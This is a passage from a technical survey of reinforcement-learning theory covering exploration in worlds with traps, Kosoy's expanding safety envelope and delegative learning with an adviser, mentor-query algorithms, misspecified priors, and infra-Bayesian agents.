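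Another way to keep an agent exploring is optimism, which UCRL2 uses in finite decision processes. In *Optimistic Agents Are Asymptotically Optimal*, Sunehag and Hutter apply it to general environments and obtain asymptotically optimal agents for any finite or compact class. If the class is finite and deterministic, they also bound the agent's errors. This is plausible because the agent permanently discards each hypothesis that proves wrong, and there are only finitely many. But such a bound doesn't help at the two-button panel, where the agent can't recover from acting on even one wrong hypothesis.

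### When a vanishing gap implies low regret

A vanishing gap implies low regret only if earlier mistakes stop mattering. They do in recoverable environments, where even the worst start eventually has almost no effect on how well an agent can still do. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* proves that if an agent is asymptotically optimal in mean in such an environment, and its discount weights meet three conditions, its undiscounted regret over m steps grows more slowly than m.

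If an environment is recoverable, the best value an agent can attain from its current position is close to what it would be if the agent had acted optimally all along. An agent that is optimal in mean comes close to attaining that value, so at late steps its prospects are nearly as good as those of an agent that knew the environment from the start.

The discount weights must be positive and never increase, and the horizon they give must grow more slowly than the agent's age. If some steps had no weight, the agent could lose reward in them without lowering its discounted total, and weights that rose and fell would have a similar effect. If the horizon grew in proportion to age, the agent might repeatedly spend a fixed share of its life exploring.

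A constant γ meets these conditions, but as the 20-step detour showed, it makes recoverability very hard to satisfy. Weights of e^(−√t)/√t work better. To cover 99 per cent of the remaining weight, an agent with these weights must plan about 940 steps ahead at step 10,000 and 9,200 steps ahead at step 1,000,000. Its horizon keeps growing, which gives it time to recover from old mistakes, but shrinks relative to its age, from 9 per cent to less than 1 per cent. With such weights, Thompson sampling has sublinear regret in every finite world where the agent can always get back to the states that matter, though the theorem gives no rate.

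Without recoverability, even an agent that knows the environment can have regret that grows in proportion to m. Because it maximises discounted reward, it may accept a permanent loss beyond its horizon in exchange for a small gain now.

### Trying everything

Exploring forever is riskier in worlds with traps. Leike observed that an agent in such a world either gets caught in a trap or is not asymptotically optimal, and Cohen and colleagues (2020) later proved this.

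The theorem applies to any event E, such as the agent's destruction. E remains accessible if the agent keeps encountering a kind of situation, recognisable by a program, in which following a certain computable plan for k steps brings about E with probability above some fixed ε > 0. Cohen and colleagues assume that the true environment contains no Heaven, meaning that the agent's value never approaches 1. Rewards of 1 may still occur infinitely often, as long as they do not fill almost the whole horizon. Under this assumption, if an agent is strongly optimal in the class of all computable environments, then with probability 1 E either happens or becomes inaccessible.

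Suppose the agent keeps coming back to a cliff, and one sequence of three moves takes it over the edge with a probability of just over 0.01. The proof first shows that the agent must complete this sequence infinitely often, unless it falls or stops coming back. Suppose it completed the sequence only five times. Some other computable environment is identical to the true one up to that point, but in that environment a sixth completion leads to Heaven. The agent's observations are the same in both environments, so it behaves the same way in both.

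Each time the agent repeats the first two moves, the third would be worth 1 in this other environment. The agent doesn't make it, and its value stays below 1 by a lasting margin because the true environment has no Heaven. If this happened infinitely often, the agent's gap in the other environment would not go to 0, and it would not be strongly optimal. A strongly optimal agent therefore cannot keep stopping after two moves. By the same argument for shorter sequences, it also cannot keep stopping after one move or keep failing to start.

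Each completed sequence carries at least a 0.01 risk of falling. The probability of surviving 1,000 of them is less than 0.00005, and the probability of surviving infinitely many is 0, so an agent that can still fall will eventually do so.

Cohen and colleagues call an agent incapacitated if it can no longer bring about its own destruction. They argue that this would be a huge loss of ability for an advanced agent in the real world, though they would not say this of a chess program. Catt (2022), in *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes that such an agent will essentially die. But the formal condition is broader than either description. An agent that puts up a fence it can never remove also makes the cliff inaccessible, and may be better off. The theorem also applies to welcome events, so the agent will find any treasure that stays within reach.

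Cohen and colleagues prove a similar result for weakly optimal agents, about events the agent could cause in situations that make up a lasting share of its time. They include Thompson sampling among these agents, but the proof for it established optimality in mean and left open whether it is weakly optimal, and neither property implies the other.

The theorem is a strong objection to asymptotic optimality as a definition of intelligence. An asymptotically optimal agent must perform well in every environment of the class, so it has to test the hypothesis that jumping leads to Heaven, no matter how improbable its prior makes it. Cohen and colleagues recall that one of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, though he might have been missing an enormous opportunity. They consider it reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring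 when the risk is no longer worth it. If they are right, Orseau's result that AIXI is not asymptotically optimal is a stronger objection to that standard than to AIXI.

The theorem does not imply that these agents have high regret, because it does not specify when the disaster happens. At γ = 0.99, falling off the cliff after 2,000 steps lowers the agent's value at the start by at most about two billionths. An agent can do well by both measures and still be certain to destroy itself, because the gap does not count what the agent has already lost and discounted value at the start gives almost no weight to what it will lose much later.

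The proof also requires a class of environments broad enough that every untried sequence of actions leads to Heaven in some environment the agent has to consider. If the agent knew that falling off a cliff never leads to Heaven, it could be strongly optimal without ever jumping. It cannot safely learn this by experiment, so the knowledge has to come from its designers or from someone who already knows about the cliff.

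## Agents given safe actions or an adviser

An agent can meet the regret standard in a world with traps if it knows some safe actions from the start, or can ask someone who knows them. The safe inspection of the two-button panel was an example. Without such knowledge, traps make it hard even to compute what an agent should do.

### Why planning becomes hard

According to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, approximating the Bayes-optimal policy is NP-hard when there may be traps, even for a small number of deterministic hypotheses. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as a large family of search problems for which nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm. Kosoy adds that checking whether a given prior is learnable is also NP-hard.

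A corridor with n forks illustrates both results. At each fork the agent turns left or right. Each hypothesis specifies three forks and one lucky turn at each. A lucky turn leads straight to Heaven. Any other turn leads to the next fork, or to Hell if there are no forks left. While the agent is in the corridor, it knows only that none of its turns so far was lucky, so its plan is a single list of n turns. If all hypotheses are equally likely and γ is close to 1, the plan's value is roughly the share of hypotheses in which the list contains a lucky turn.

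Finding a list that works in every hypothesis is the same problem as 3-SAT, a standard NP-hard problem. Each fork corresponds to a true-or-false variable, and each hypothesis to a condition on three of those variables. If such a list exists, it takes the agent to Heaven within n steps whichever hypothesis is true, so the class is learnable. If none exists, every list fails in at least one of the m hypotheses, and the average regret stays at about 1/m or more however patient the agent is. A fast test for learnability would therefore also be a fast way to solve 3-SAT. Approximation helps little. Random turns reach Heaven in seven-eighths of the hypotheses on average, and finding a list that does noticeably better is NP-hard even when a perfect one exists.

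Here, "a small number" of hypotheses means that m grows only moderately with n. In deterministic worlds whose states the agent can see, a planner could go through every set of hypotheses that might still be possible. Ten hypotheses have 1,024 such sets, which is manageable, but a hundred have more than 10^30. Posterior sampling avoids going through these sets by planning for one hypothesis at a time, but it relies on the agent surviving its wrong guesses.

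### The expanding safety envelope

Learnable priors are hard to recognise in general, so Kosoy looked for a kind that is easy to recognise, and called the idea the expanding safety envelope. Each hypothesis comes with a list, for each state, of actions that are safe if the hypothesis is true. A list may leave out some safe actions, but it must include one that is optimal for a sufficiently far-sighted agent. An action is certified in a state if it is on that state's list under every hypothesis the agent still considers possible.

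The agent takes certified actions at random until it settles into a set of states that it keeps revisiting. It stays there long enough to learn where the certified actions lead, and drops the hypotheses that predicted otherwise. Fewer hypotheses then have to agree to certify an action, so more actions may become certified, and the agent repeats the process with the larger set of actions.

An example environment is a building with five states: Rooms 1, 2 and 3, a Garden where every reward is 1, and a Pit with no exit. Every reward in the rooms and the Pit is 0. Each room has a left door and a right door.

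- In Room 1, one door opens into Room 2 and the other is locked.
- In Room 2, the door on the same side as the one that opened leads to Room 3, and the other leads to the Pit.
- In Room 3, one door leads to the Garden and the other to the Pit.

Rooms 2 and 3 each also have a back door, which is always safe. From Room 2 it leads to Room 1. From Room 3 it leads to Room 2 if the Garden is on the left, and to Room 1 if the Garden is on the right. The agent knows these rules, but not which door opens in Room 1 or which side the Garden is on, so it has four hypotheses.

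| Round | Newly certified actions | Where the agent moves | What it learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | both doors in Room 1, both back doors | Rooms 1 and 2 | which door opens in Room 1 (two hypotheses remain) |
| 2 | the matching door in Room 2 | Rooms 1, 2 and 3 | where the back door of Room 3 leads (one hypothesis remains) |
| 3 | the Garden door in Room 3 | the Garden | nothing more to learn |

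The agent never risks the Pit. An informed agent reaches the Garden in three steps. An agent that uses only certified actions, but chooses them efficiently instead of at random, needs at most seven. The four-step delay reduces value by at most 1 − γ⁴, which is about 0.04 at γ = 0.99 and 0.0004 at γ = 0.9999. Random exploration takes longer, but the resulting loss also vanishes as γ approaches 1.

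The result depends on the odd back door in Room 3. If it always led to Room 2, no safe action would let the agent distinguish the last two hypotheses, and Room 3 would pose the same problem as the two-button panel. The envelope would stop growing, and the agent would stay safe in three rooms without reward. Its regret would be close to 1, although this would not count as a failure if regret were measured against the best policy the agent could have discovered safely.

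A computer can check in advance whether the envelope will grow far enough, and the check takes time polynomial in the number of hypotheses and states. Under each hypothesis, the sets of states in which a randomly exploring agent can settle don't overlap, so there are at most as many sets as states. Kosoy argues that one can treat later rounds as if the same were true. The check then has to track only a short list of outcomes instead of every possible history.

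However, the check can reject a learnable class. Suppose the agent can inspect the two buttons in one place, and a one-way door leads from there to the panel. Going through the door is certified in both worlds, because it is safe for anyone who knows which button is good. A randomly exploring agent may go through before inspecting the buttons, and at the panel no action is certified. The class is still learnable, because a careful agent would inspect the buttons first and have almost no regret.

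Optimistic algorithms such as UCRL2 fail when trying an action can be fatal, whereas AIXI with a dogmatic prior refuses to try even actions that would waste only a single step. Kosoy's principle is to be optimistic where resolving uncertainty risks little and pessimistic where it risks a lot. In the building, the agent freely tries the doors in Room 1, where the worst outcome is a locked door, but doesn't touch the doors in Room 3 until it has other evidence about them. This is not Bayes-optimal, because an impatient agent that was 99 per cent sure where the Garden was would do best, according to its own prior, to open the door at once. Kosoy suggests only that the principle may be a good enough approximation.

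The same idea could help with mistakes that are reversible but take a long time to undo. UCRL2's regret bound grows with the diameter, so a single cellar that takes a million steps to leave weakens the guarantee for the whole world, even if a sensible agent would never go there. An envelope that excluded the cellar until the agent knew more should allow a better bound. Kosoy expects this but has left open which regret bounds hold for priors that pass the check.

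When a prior fails the check, one could find the most probable part of it that passes and have the agent act as if the truth lay in that part. If the agent is wrong, it may fall into a trap, but it should then do its best to avoid further ones. Kosoy speculated that finding the most probable part is related to the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems efficient algorithms cannot improve on certain approximations. If so, an efficient algorithm could not find the most probable part, but it could find one whose probability is within some fixed ratio of the highest.

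### Delegating to an adviser

Someone has to supply the lists of safe actions. Kosoy argues that no agent can avoid traps without prior knowledge, and that people have this knowledge for every task they can do themselves. Much of it is intuitive and hard to write down, so in delegative reinforcement learning the agent gets it by watching a person act.

At each step, the agent either acts or delegates to an adviser. If it delegates, it sees what the adviser did and what happened next. The adviser must never take an action that is a trap, and in every state it must take an optimal action with a probability above some number ε. An adviser can meet both conditions and still be quite poor. In the lever game no pull is a trap, so someone who pulls levers at random qualifies for any ε below 1/2. An agent that always delegated to this person would have a regret of 0.2 at every γ, because half the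 pulls would lose 0.4. The agent therefore has to learn to do better than its adviser.

Each hypothesis now describes both a world and how the adviser behaves in it. The agent has a finite list of N hypotheses, all equally likely at the start, about an MDP with finitely many states. It uses a form of posterior sampling:

1. It draws a hypothesis and follows the best policy for it during an interval whose length is of order (1 − γ)^(−1/4).
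2. Before each action, it checks whether the adviser might take that action in this state under every remaining hypothesis. If not, it delegates.
3. It updates its probabilities on everything it sees, including the adviser's choices, and discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold of order (1 − γ)^(1/4).

Ignoring constants, the intervals last ten steps and the threshold is 0.1 when γ = 0.9999. If the agent discards the hypothesis it is following, it takes only actions it knows to be safe until the interval ends, and delegates when it knows of none.

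Suppose that A is the good button on the two-button panel and the agent draws the correct world, X. Pressing A is best in X, but the adviser would never press A in Y, so the agent delegates. The adviser presses A, which sends the agent to Heaven and rules out Y. One delegation reduces the regret from at least 1/2 in one of the worlds to 0 in both. The actions that the adviser might take serve the same purpose as the lists in the safety envelope. The algorithm also avoids the NP-hard planning problem, because it computes a separate policy for each hypothesis rather than planning for all of them together.

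Kosoy proves that for γ close enough to 1, the regret under every hypothesis is at most a constant times

[N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + A) · (t + 1) · (1 − γ)]^(1/4),

where A is the number of actions and t, averaged over the hypotheses, measures how costly a recoverable mistake can be. The number of delegations is of order (1 − γ)^(−1/4). If the agent plans 16 times as far ahead, the bound on its regret halves and the number of delegations roughly doubles, so it delegates a smaller and smaller share of its steps.

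The theorem shows that a regret guarantee is possible in environments with traps and no resets, but the planning horizon it requires is far from practical. With two hypotheses, two actions, ε = 0.1 and t = 20, and leaving out the constant, the agent has to plan about 110 million steps ahead for the bound to fall to 0.1. Going from 10 hypotheses to 100 multiplies the required horizon by two million.

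The guarantee also requires that the adviser never take an action that the true hypothesis rules out. If the adviser does so even once, the agent's probability for the true hypothesis drops to 0 and stays there. Kosoy has proposed allowing the adviser a small rate of damage and limiting how far the agent may depart from the adviser's behaviour.

The adviser must also be ready to take over at any step, which is unrealistic if the steps are short. Treating 20 steps as one long action would give the adviser more time, but two choices per step would produce 1,048,576 such actions, and the bound gets worse as the number of actions grows. The probability that the adviser gets all 20 steps right may also be as low as ε²⁰. Finally, the theory assumes that an action has the same effect whoever takes it. Kosoy concedes that this is never quite true, since the adviser at least remembers having acted.

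### Asking a mentor about unfamiliar situations

An agent that will never see exactly the same situation twice cannot work through a finite list of states. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) uses similarity between situations instead. At each step, the agent sees its situation described by n numbers, then either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the product of these probabilities over T steps is the agent's chance of surviving them all. The regret is the mentor's chance of survival minus the agent's. The agent never observes the probabilities, so it learns only from the mentor's answers.

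The main assumption is local generalisation. If the agent takes the mentor's action from one situation and uses it in another, the added risk is at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations. For example, advice about a 3-millimetre spot on an X-ray should be nearly as good for a 3.1-millimetre spot.

This assumption is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the agent asks about a vanishing share of its steps, its worst-case regret goes to 1 as T grows. They divide the interval from 0 to 1 into many small sections and choose the safe action separately in each, so that advice about one section gives no information about the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million steps, and the agent asks 1,000 questions. It has to guess in at least 9,000 sections and gets about 450,000 steps wrong. With L = 1, a wrong action carries an average risk of 0.000025,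 the largest that local generalisation allows when the safe action changes so often. These risks add up to leave the agent with a survival chance of about 0.00001, while the mentor is certain to survive.

The agent can succeed if it knows that the mentor's policy belongs to a simple enough class. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations in which the class allows every possible pattern of yes-or-no choices. Rules of the form "operate if the spot is larger than a certain size" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule gives yes for a small spot and no for a larger one. In the impossibility proof, the dimension equals the number of sections. A finite VC dimension is enough if the situations come from distributions that are not too concentrated. If an adversary may choose each situation exactly, the theorem requires a finite Littlestone dimension, a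 stricter measure that limits how many mistakes an adversary can force a good learner to make.

The algorithm has two parts. The first predicts the mentor's action by a weighted vote of the policies in the class, and queries the mentor at random times to correct the weights, which keeps the number of mistakes small. The second compares the current situation with earlier ones in which the mentor chose the predicted action, and queries the mentor if none is close enough, which keeps the harm from each mistake small. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the regret falls as T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the number of queries grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)).

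The first paper left open whether an agent with a single attempt could also earn high reward in an irreversible MDP while asking the mentor less and less often. Plaut and colleagues answered this in 2025 with a similar algorithm and different settings. If one number describes each situation and T = 100 million, then, again ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent asks about a million questions and makes about 100 mistakes. Each mistake happens within 0.0001 of a case the mentor has already handled, so for L = 1 the total added risk is at most 0.01.

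To get from safety to reward, the proof compares the agent's path with the one the mentor would have taken from the same start. The two paths can differ only to the extent of the accumulated risk, but once they do, the agent may lose everything that is left. Its loss of reward is therefore at most about T times the total risk, which is a million over the 100 million steps, or 0.01 per step. In general, both the lost reward and the number of questions grow as

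T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)).

These rates get much worse as n increases, because the agent has to ask about enough situations to cover the whole space of descriptions. With ten numbers instead of one, the same formula gives 43 million questions in 100 million steps and a loss of 0.43 per step. Reducing the loss to 0.01 per step would take 10^44 steps. Plaut and colleagues call their bounds only barely sublinear in such cases, and expect that giving the agent recorded examples at the start would help. Their agent must also measure distances between situations perfectly, which amounts to always recognising when a situation is unfamiliar.

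Plaut and colleagues set a lower standard than Kosoy in one respect. Their agent never sees any reward and learns only to match its mentor, so it will be mediocre if its mentor is. Kosoy's agent can approach the best possible value even if its adviser takes the optimal action only one time in ten. However, Plaut and colleagues need no prior over worlds and can handle infinitely many states.

### Where the adviser's knowledge comes from

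An adviser makes X and Y learnable together only because the class excludes bad advisers. If the agent also had to consider an adviser who presses the fatal button in each world, it couldn't tell which world it was in from seeing the adviser press A, and the class would be unlearnable again. The theorems therefore replace an assumption about the world with the assumption that an adviser who already knows the world will avoid fatal actions.

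In the 2018 outline of the programme, Kosoy compared the agent's reliance on its adviser to the way children explore a great deal while relying on their parents to keep them away from dangers they don't yet understand. But Kosoy admitted that this seems to move the difficulty elsewhere, because the parents' knowledge also has to come from somewhere. Evolution may have supplied part of it, but the chain of teachers must end at some point.

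Jessica Taylor questioned whether a suitable adviser would exist. An AI might, for example, be halfway through building a nuclear reactor when it delegates the next step to someone who doesn't understand reactors. People who act sensibly on their own may not do so in the middle of another agent's plan. Kosoy agreed that this is a real problem and proposed that the adviser keep a diary of the reasons for each action. The agent would have to continue the diary whenever it acted in the adviser's place. The adviser would not build a reactor without first reading an explanation of it, so the agent would not do so either.

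The diary may keep the agent's plans intelligible, but it also limits them. The regret bound requires that the adviser has some chance of taking the optimal action in every state, so it does not cover a plan the adviser would never begin. When two hypotheses differ about a distant, irreversible outcome, the agent cannot find out by experiment which is right, and Kosoy accepts that it must then rely on human judgement.

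The objection matters more for a definition of general intelligence than for a theory of how to build safe agents. An agent for surgery or driving can use knowledge that surgeons and drivers already have, so the theory only has to show that the agent can acquire it without killing anyone. A definition of general intelligence should also apply to the first agent that had to deal with a trap, which had no adviser to learn from, just as humanity as a whole never had one.

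## When the true world is missing from the prior

Every guarantee so far, with or without an adviser, assumes that the true environment is one of the agent's hypotheses. The linking theorem, for instance, divides by the true environment's prior weight, which is 0 if that environment is missing. Learning theorists call the setting nonrealizable and the prior misspecified when the prior leaves out the true environment.

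*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* treats a prior that omits the true world as the normal situation for any agent that could exist. Such an agent can approximate Bayes-optimality only if its hypotheses are simple enough to simulate, and the real world is too complex for that. Even AIXI, which considers every computable environment, leaves out worlds that contain another AIXI, because AIXI is not computable. Including an exact model of the agent among its own hypotheses would also lead to a contradiction, because the agent could do the opposite of whatever the model predicted.

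### A low-regret policy that fails on a simple pattern

An agent with low regret throughout a broad class can still do badly just outside it. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives an example. Action X always earns 1 and action Y always earns 0. The agent also sees a stream of zeros and ones, which has no effect on its reward. Its hypothesis class contains only bandits, in which each symbol can depend only on the latest action.

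Consider the policy of playing Y for as long as the stream goes 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, and playing X forever after the first deviation. If the symbols are fair coin tosses, the regret is

(1 − γ)/(1 − γ/2),

which is about 0.02 at γ = 0.99 and 0.0002 at γ = 0.9999. No bandit keeps the pattern going for more than about 2.2 steps on average, so the policy learns the whole class. But in a world where the symbols really do alternate, it plays Y forever and has a regret of 1.

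Allowing for noise doesn't help, because a policy that plays Y whenever the stream approximately alternates also has low regret in every bandit. A wider class has the same problem with other streams. Finite-state worlds include one that alternates, but none of them is likely to produce a stream with a 1 at every square-free position (one not divisible by 4, 9 or any other square above 1) and a 0 elsewhere. A policy can therefore learn all communicating finite-state worlds and still fail whenever it sees this sequence, which a short program can produce.

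The essay concedes that the example is contrived, since it's unclear why anyone would end up with an agent that has this flaw. A Bayes-optimal agent would not have the flaw if it knew that its actions don't influence the stream and gave every finite sequence a nonzero probability. Replacing Y with X would then raise its expected reward after any history. This guarantee no longer holds once the agent considers worlds in which its actions do influence what it sees.

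### Messages that promise a reward

In the essay's next example, a Bayes-optimal agent is deceived. In a numerical version, the reward is 1 for playing X and seeing a good symbol. Playing Y reduces the reward by 0.1, and each bad symbol reduces it by 0.9. In the true world, the symbols again do not depend on the actions, so the agent should always play X.

From step 1,000, however, the symbols spell out a message in Morse code. It says that the agent's actions have made no difference so far, but if the agent plays Y until step 2,000, all symbols from step 2,000 to step 4,000 will be good. The agent complies, and at step 2,000 a new message appears instead of the reward. It apologises for the lie and promises good symbols from step 4,000 to step 8,000 if the agent plays Y until step 4,000. Each later message doubles the step numbers again.

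Suppose that, for every k, an agent gives prior weight 2^(−k) to the hypothesis that the first k − 1 promises are lies and the kth is true. Each broken promise refutes one hypothesis, and exactly half of the remaining weight belongs to the hypothesis that the next promise is true. After nine broken promises, the agent therefore trusts the tenth as much as it trusted the first.

At the start of a message at step N, the agent compares a cost of 0.1 for N steps with an even chance of gaining 0.45 for the following 2N steps, since about half the symbols would be good anyway. Complying is Bayes-optimal if

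½ · 0.45 · γᴺ(1 + γᴺ) > 0.1,

which holds as long as γᴺ is above 1/3. The agent therefore stops believing the messages only when the promised reward is too far away to matter:

| γ | Last message the agent obeys | It plays Y until | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9999 | starts at step 8,000 | step 16,000 | 0.070 |
| 0.999999 | starts at step 1,024,000 | step 2,048,000 | 0.087 |

The time an agent obeys grows in proportion to how far ahead it looks, so its regret does not go to 0 as it becomes more patient. The largest possible regret in this world is 0.1.

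None of the hypotheses contains a trap. Under each one, an agent that ignores the true promise loses a fixed number of good symbols, and this loss vanishes as γ approaches 1. The class is therefore learnable, and always playing X learns it. Always playing X would also have no regret in the true world, where every promise is a lie. The Bayes-optimal policies learn the class too, but the class doesn't include that world. If the prior gave it a weight of 0.01, even the most patient agent would stop complying after nine broken promises, and its regret would go to 0.

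A simplicity prior might prevent the deception, because the hypothesis that the agent gains by doing the opposite of what the messages recommend is about as simple as the hypothesis that the messages are true. For prediction alone, Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane proved in 2011 that if every even bit of a sequence is 1, Solomonoff induction learns to predict those bits, even if the odd bits follow no computable rule. It is an open question whether this still holds when the even bits are only usually 1. The essay also leaves open whether the result extends to agents, since a large promised reward can influence an agent even if the agent assigns it a small probability.

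### Bayesians and regret minimisers in a market

Agents that rely on a prior and agents that minimise regret can also compete directly. Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025), in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, analysed such a contest among investors. At each step one of S states occurs, with fixed probabilities q that the investors don't know. Each state has an asset that pays 1 if the state occurs and nothing otherwise. The investors divide their wealth, which totals 1, among the assets, and the price of each asset is the total amount invested in it.

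If one investor has put 60 per cent of its wealth on the state that occurs and another has put 30 per cent, the first investor's wealth doubles relative to the second's, whatever the prices. The growth of an investor's wealth therefore depends on the logarithm of the share it put on each state that occurred, which is a forecaster's log loss with the sign reversed. A Bayesian maximises expected growth by investing in proportion to its current probabilities.

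Regret in this market is a total over T steps, not a discounted average. It is the difference in log wealth between the investor and the best fixed division of wealth, chosen with hindsight. For two investors n and m who start with equal wealth,

log(wealth of n / wealth of m) = R(m) − R(n).

An investor survives if its share of total wealth stays above some positive constant, and vanishes if the share goes to 0. By the formula, an investor survives exactly when its regret never exceeds any competitor's by more than some constant.

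An investor who knows q still has some regret, because the observed frequencies differ slightly from the probabilities, and its expected regret approaches (S − 1)/2. A Bayesian with finitely many models, one of them correct, does almost as well. Its wealth always equals what it would have if it had split its initial wealth among the models according to the prior and let each one invest its share. If the correct model has a prior weight of 0.01, the Bayesian's regret therefore exceeds that of an investor who knows q by at most log 100, or about 4.6, as in the bound for Solomonoff induction.

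No-regret algorithms need no list of models, and the best ones have regret of order log T. Their regret per step goes to 0, so they learn in the sense used for bandits. But their total regret grows without limit, and the Bayesian drives them out of the market. With two states, a typical no-regret learner falls behind by about ½ log T, which leaves it with roughly a thousandth of the Bayesian's wealth after a million steps. If two learners both have regret that grows as log T, the one with the larger constant factor is driven out.

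The Bayesian loses this advantage if the correct model is missing from its prior. Its beliefs then converge to the model closest to q, and its regret grows in proportion to T. In one simulation by Easley and colleagues, the two states had probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, but the Bayesian's closest model assigned them 0.8 and 0.2. It competed against a no-regret learner whose options included the correct 0.7/0.3 split. The Bayesian still held at least half the wealth for about half of the first 10,000 steps, because it settled on its model quickly. In the second half of the million-step run, the no-regret learner held almost all the wealth.

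Suppose a Bayesian's best model is a small distance ε from q. The Bayesian is expected to hold less than half the wealth after at most on the order of 1/ε² steps if its competitor has constant regret, 1/ε³ if the competitor's regret grows as log T, and 1/ε⁴ if it grows as √T. For ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, these bounds are ten thousand, a million and a hundred million steps.

Faulty updating is just as harmful, even when the correct model is in the prior. Suppose that at each step the Bayesian gives slightly too much weight to either the new observation or its previous beliefs, with equal probability, which multiplies its accumulated log odds by 1 − η or 1 + η respectively. The errors average out to zero, but one of each multiplies the log odds by 1 − η², which is less than 1. With η = 0.1, evidence typically loses more than 99 per cent of its influence within 1,000 steps. The Bayesian's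 beliefs keep fluctuating with recent observations, and its regret grows in proportion to T however small η is.

To combine the strengths of both approaches, Easley and colleagues propose an investor that follows the Bayesian strategy while simulating a no-regret algorithm on the same data. If the Bayesian strategy falls too far behind the simulation, the investor switches permanently to the no-regret strategy. The threshold for switching after t steps grows roughly as √t. When the prior includes the correct model, the Bayesian strategy can still fall behind through bad luck, but the probability that it crosses the threshold over T steps is at most 1/T, so the investor's expected regret remains bounded. When the prior excludes the correct model, total regret is at most of order √T, up to logarithmic factors.

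This threshold protects a Bayesian whose prior includes the true world but harms one whose prior omits it. In the simulated market, with equal prior weights on three models and T set to a million, the investor would switch only after about 560,000 steps. By then, a pure no-regret investor would be at least 10^6800 times as wealthy. The difference in regret stays constant after the switch, so the Bayesian investor formally survives, but with a negligible share of the wealth.

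Another of their methods deals with a market whose probabilities change. After each Bayesian update at step t, the investor adds t^(−2) to the weight of every model and rescales the weights. Suppose the probabilities switch from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.3 and 0.7 after 10,000 steps, and the investor has a model for each case. An ordinary Bayesian needs about another 10,000 steps to favor the second model. With the modified update, the second model still has a weight of about 10^(−8) at the switch and recovers in about 54 steps. Regret stays bounded if the probabilities never change, and otherwise grows as the number of periods times log T. But the method cannot add a model that was missing from the prior.

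The market is an easier world than most where Bayes-optimality and learnability conflict. Investments don't affect which state occurs, and everyone sees the state, so nobody has to explore. The only trap is to invest nothing in a state that then occurs, and Easley and colleagues rule this out by requiring a minimum investment in every asset. They also note that extinction depends on wealth compounding; a slow learner can keep earning where rewards add up instead.

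### Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

Kosoy's response to misspecification is infra-Bayesianism, in which a hypothesis need not be a complete environment. It is a law, which fixes some regularities and leaves everything else open, without even assigning it probabilities. A law Λ is compatible with many environments, and the agent judges a policy by the worst of them:

V(π, Λ) = min over μ compatible with Λ of V(π, μ).

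Regret under Λ is defined as before, but with this worst-case value. If the true environment is compatible with Λ, the agent's value there is at least V(π, Λ). An agent with low regret under Λ therefore gets almost the best value any policy can guarantee under that law, even though the true environment was not one of its hypotheses.

For example, a law might state that playing X produces symbol 1 with a probability between 17 and 31 per cent, while playing Y makes symbols 2 and 3 equally likely. If symbol 1 is disastrous, the agent should play X, because the law limits the risk to 31 per cent. Under Y, symbols 2 and 3 could both have probability zero, in which case symbol 1 would come up every time.

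This framework keeps both a Bayes-optimal policy and a regret guarantee. The agent puts a prior on laws and maximises its average worst-case value, and the linking theorem holds with the same proof. Every class of bandit laws is learnable, and so is every class of finite-state laws under which the agent can always get from one state to another. Complete environments also count as laws, so the two-button panel remains unlearnable.

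*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* contrasts this with the usual approach to misspecification, which allows extra regret in proportion to the distance between the true environment and the nearest hypothesis. As far as Kosoy can tell, an ordinary Bayes-optimal policy need not satisfy such a bound. But if one rewrites each hypothesis as a law that allows deviations with a penalty, the Bayes-optimal policy for these laws does satisfy it.

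Laws can also remove the weakness for square-free numbers. Suppose that each 1 in the stream now adds 10 to the agent's loss, playing Y adds 1, and one law requires a 0 at every position divisible by 4 or 9. The worst stream for an agent that always plays X has a 1 at all remaining positions, for an average loss of 6.67 per step. The square-free stream has fewer 1s, and its average loss is only 6.08. But if the agent plays Y whenever it sees the square-free stream, its loss on that stream rises to 7.08, making that stream the worst case. A policy with this weakness has a regret of at least 0.41 per step under the law, so an agent that has learned the law cannot have the weakness.

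The guarantee is weaker when the true world gives more reward than the law requires. In the world of the deceiving messages, a law might state only the penalties for playing Y and for bad symbols. Its worst case is an endless run of bad symbols, in which playing X still earns 0.1 per step. In the true world half the symbols are good, so the agent earns 0.45 even if it always plays Y, and the guarantee of 0.1 doesn't rule out always playing Y. The essay on performance guarantees adds that the messages could also deceive a Bayes-optimal agent of this kind if it had a contrived prior over laws.

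To illustrate the problem, the essay describes an agent that has learned that a hot stove burns its hand. If enough good things happen that none of its laws can explain, the guarantee doesn't prevent it from touching the stove again. Kosoy replied that an agent has to explore in order to learn, and that early chemists must have looked just as foolish. The essay's author accepted that some exploration is unavoidable, but still found it strange that better weather could make an agent disregard what it had learned about stoves. Kosoy then suggested that with a rich enough prior, an agent may never be able to conclude that the stove always burns.

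One proposed remedy is a law that limits the average loss from everything unrelated to the stove, but it is hard to choose the averaging period. Any fixed period fails in a world where good and bad spells keep getting longer, and a period that depends on γ would undermine the definition of learnability, which requires the hypotheses to stay the same as γ approaches 1. The essay concludes that the provable guarantees are still quite weak, though better than those of the classical theory.

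*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) presents the first working infra-Bayesian agent, for problems in which actions don't affect later situations. When some probabilities were left unspecified, the agent had lower worst-case regret than classical learning agents. It also chose the best strategy in Newcomb's problem, where the reward depends on an earlier prediction of the agent's choice.

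### Agents that predict themselves

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* takes the opposite approach. It extends AIXI's hypothesis class to include worlds that contain similar agents, rather than allowing hypotheses to be incomplete. Each hypothesis is a universe that covers both the environment and the agent's own behaviour. The agent therefore predicts its own actions along with its observations, and its actions can be evidence about what similar agents will do.

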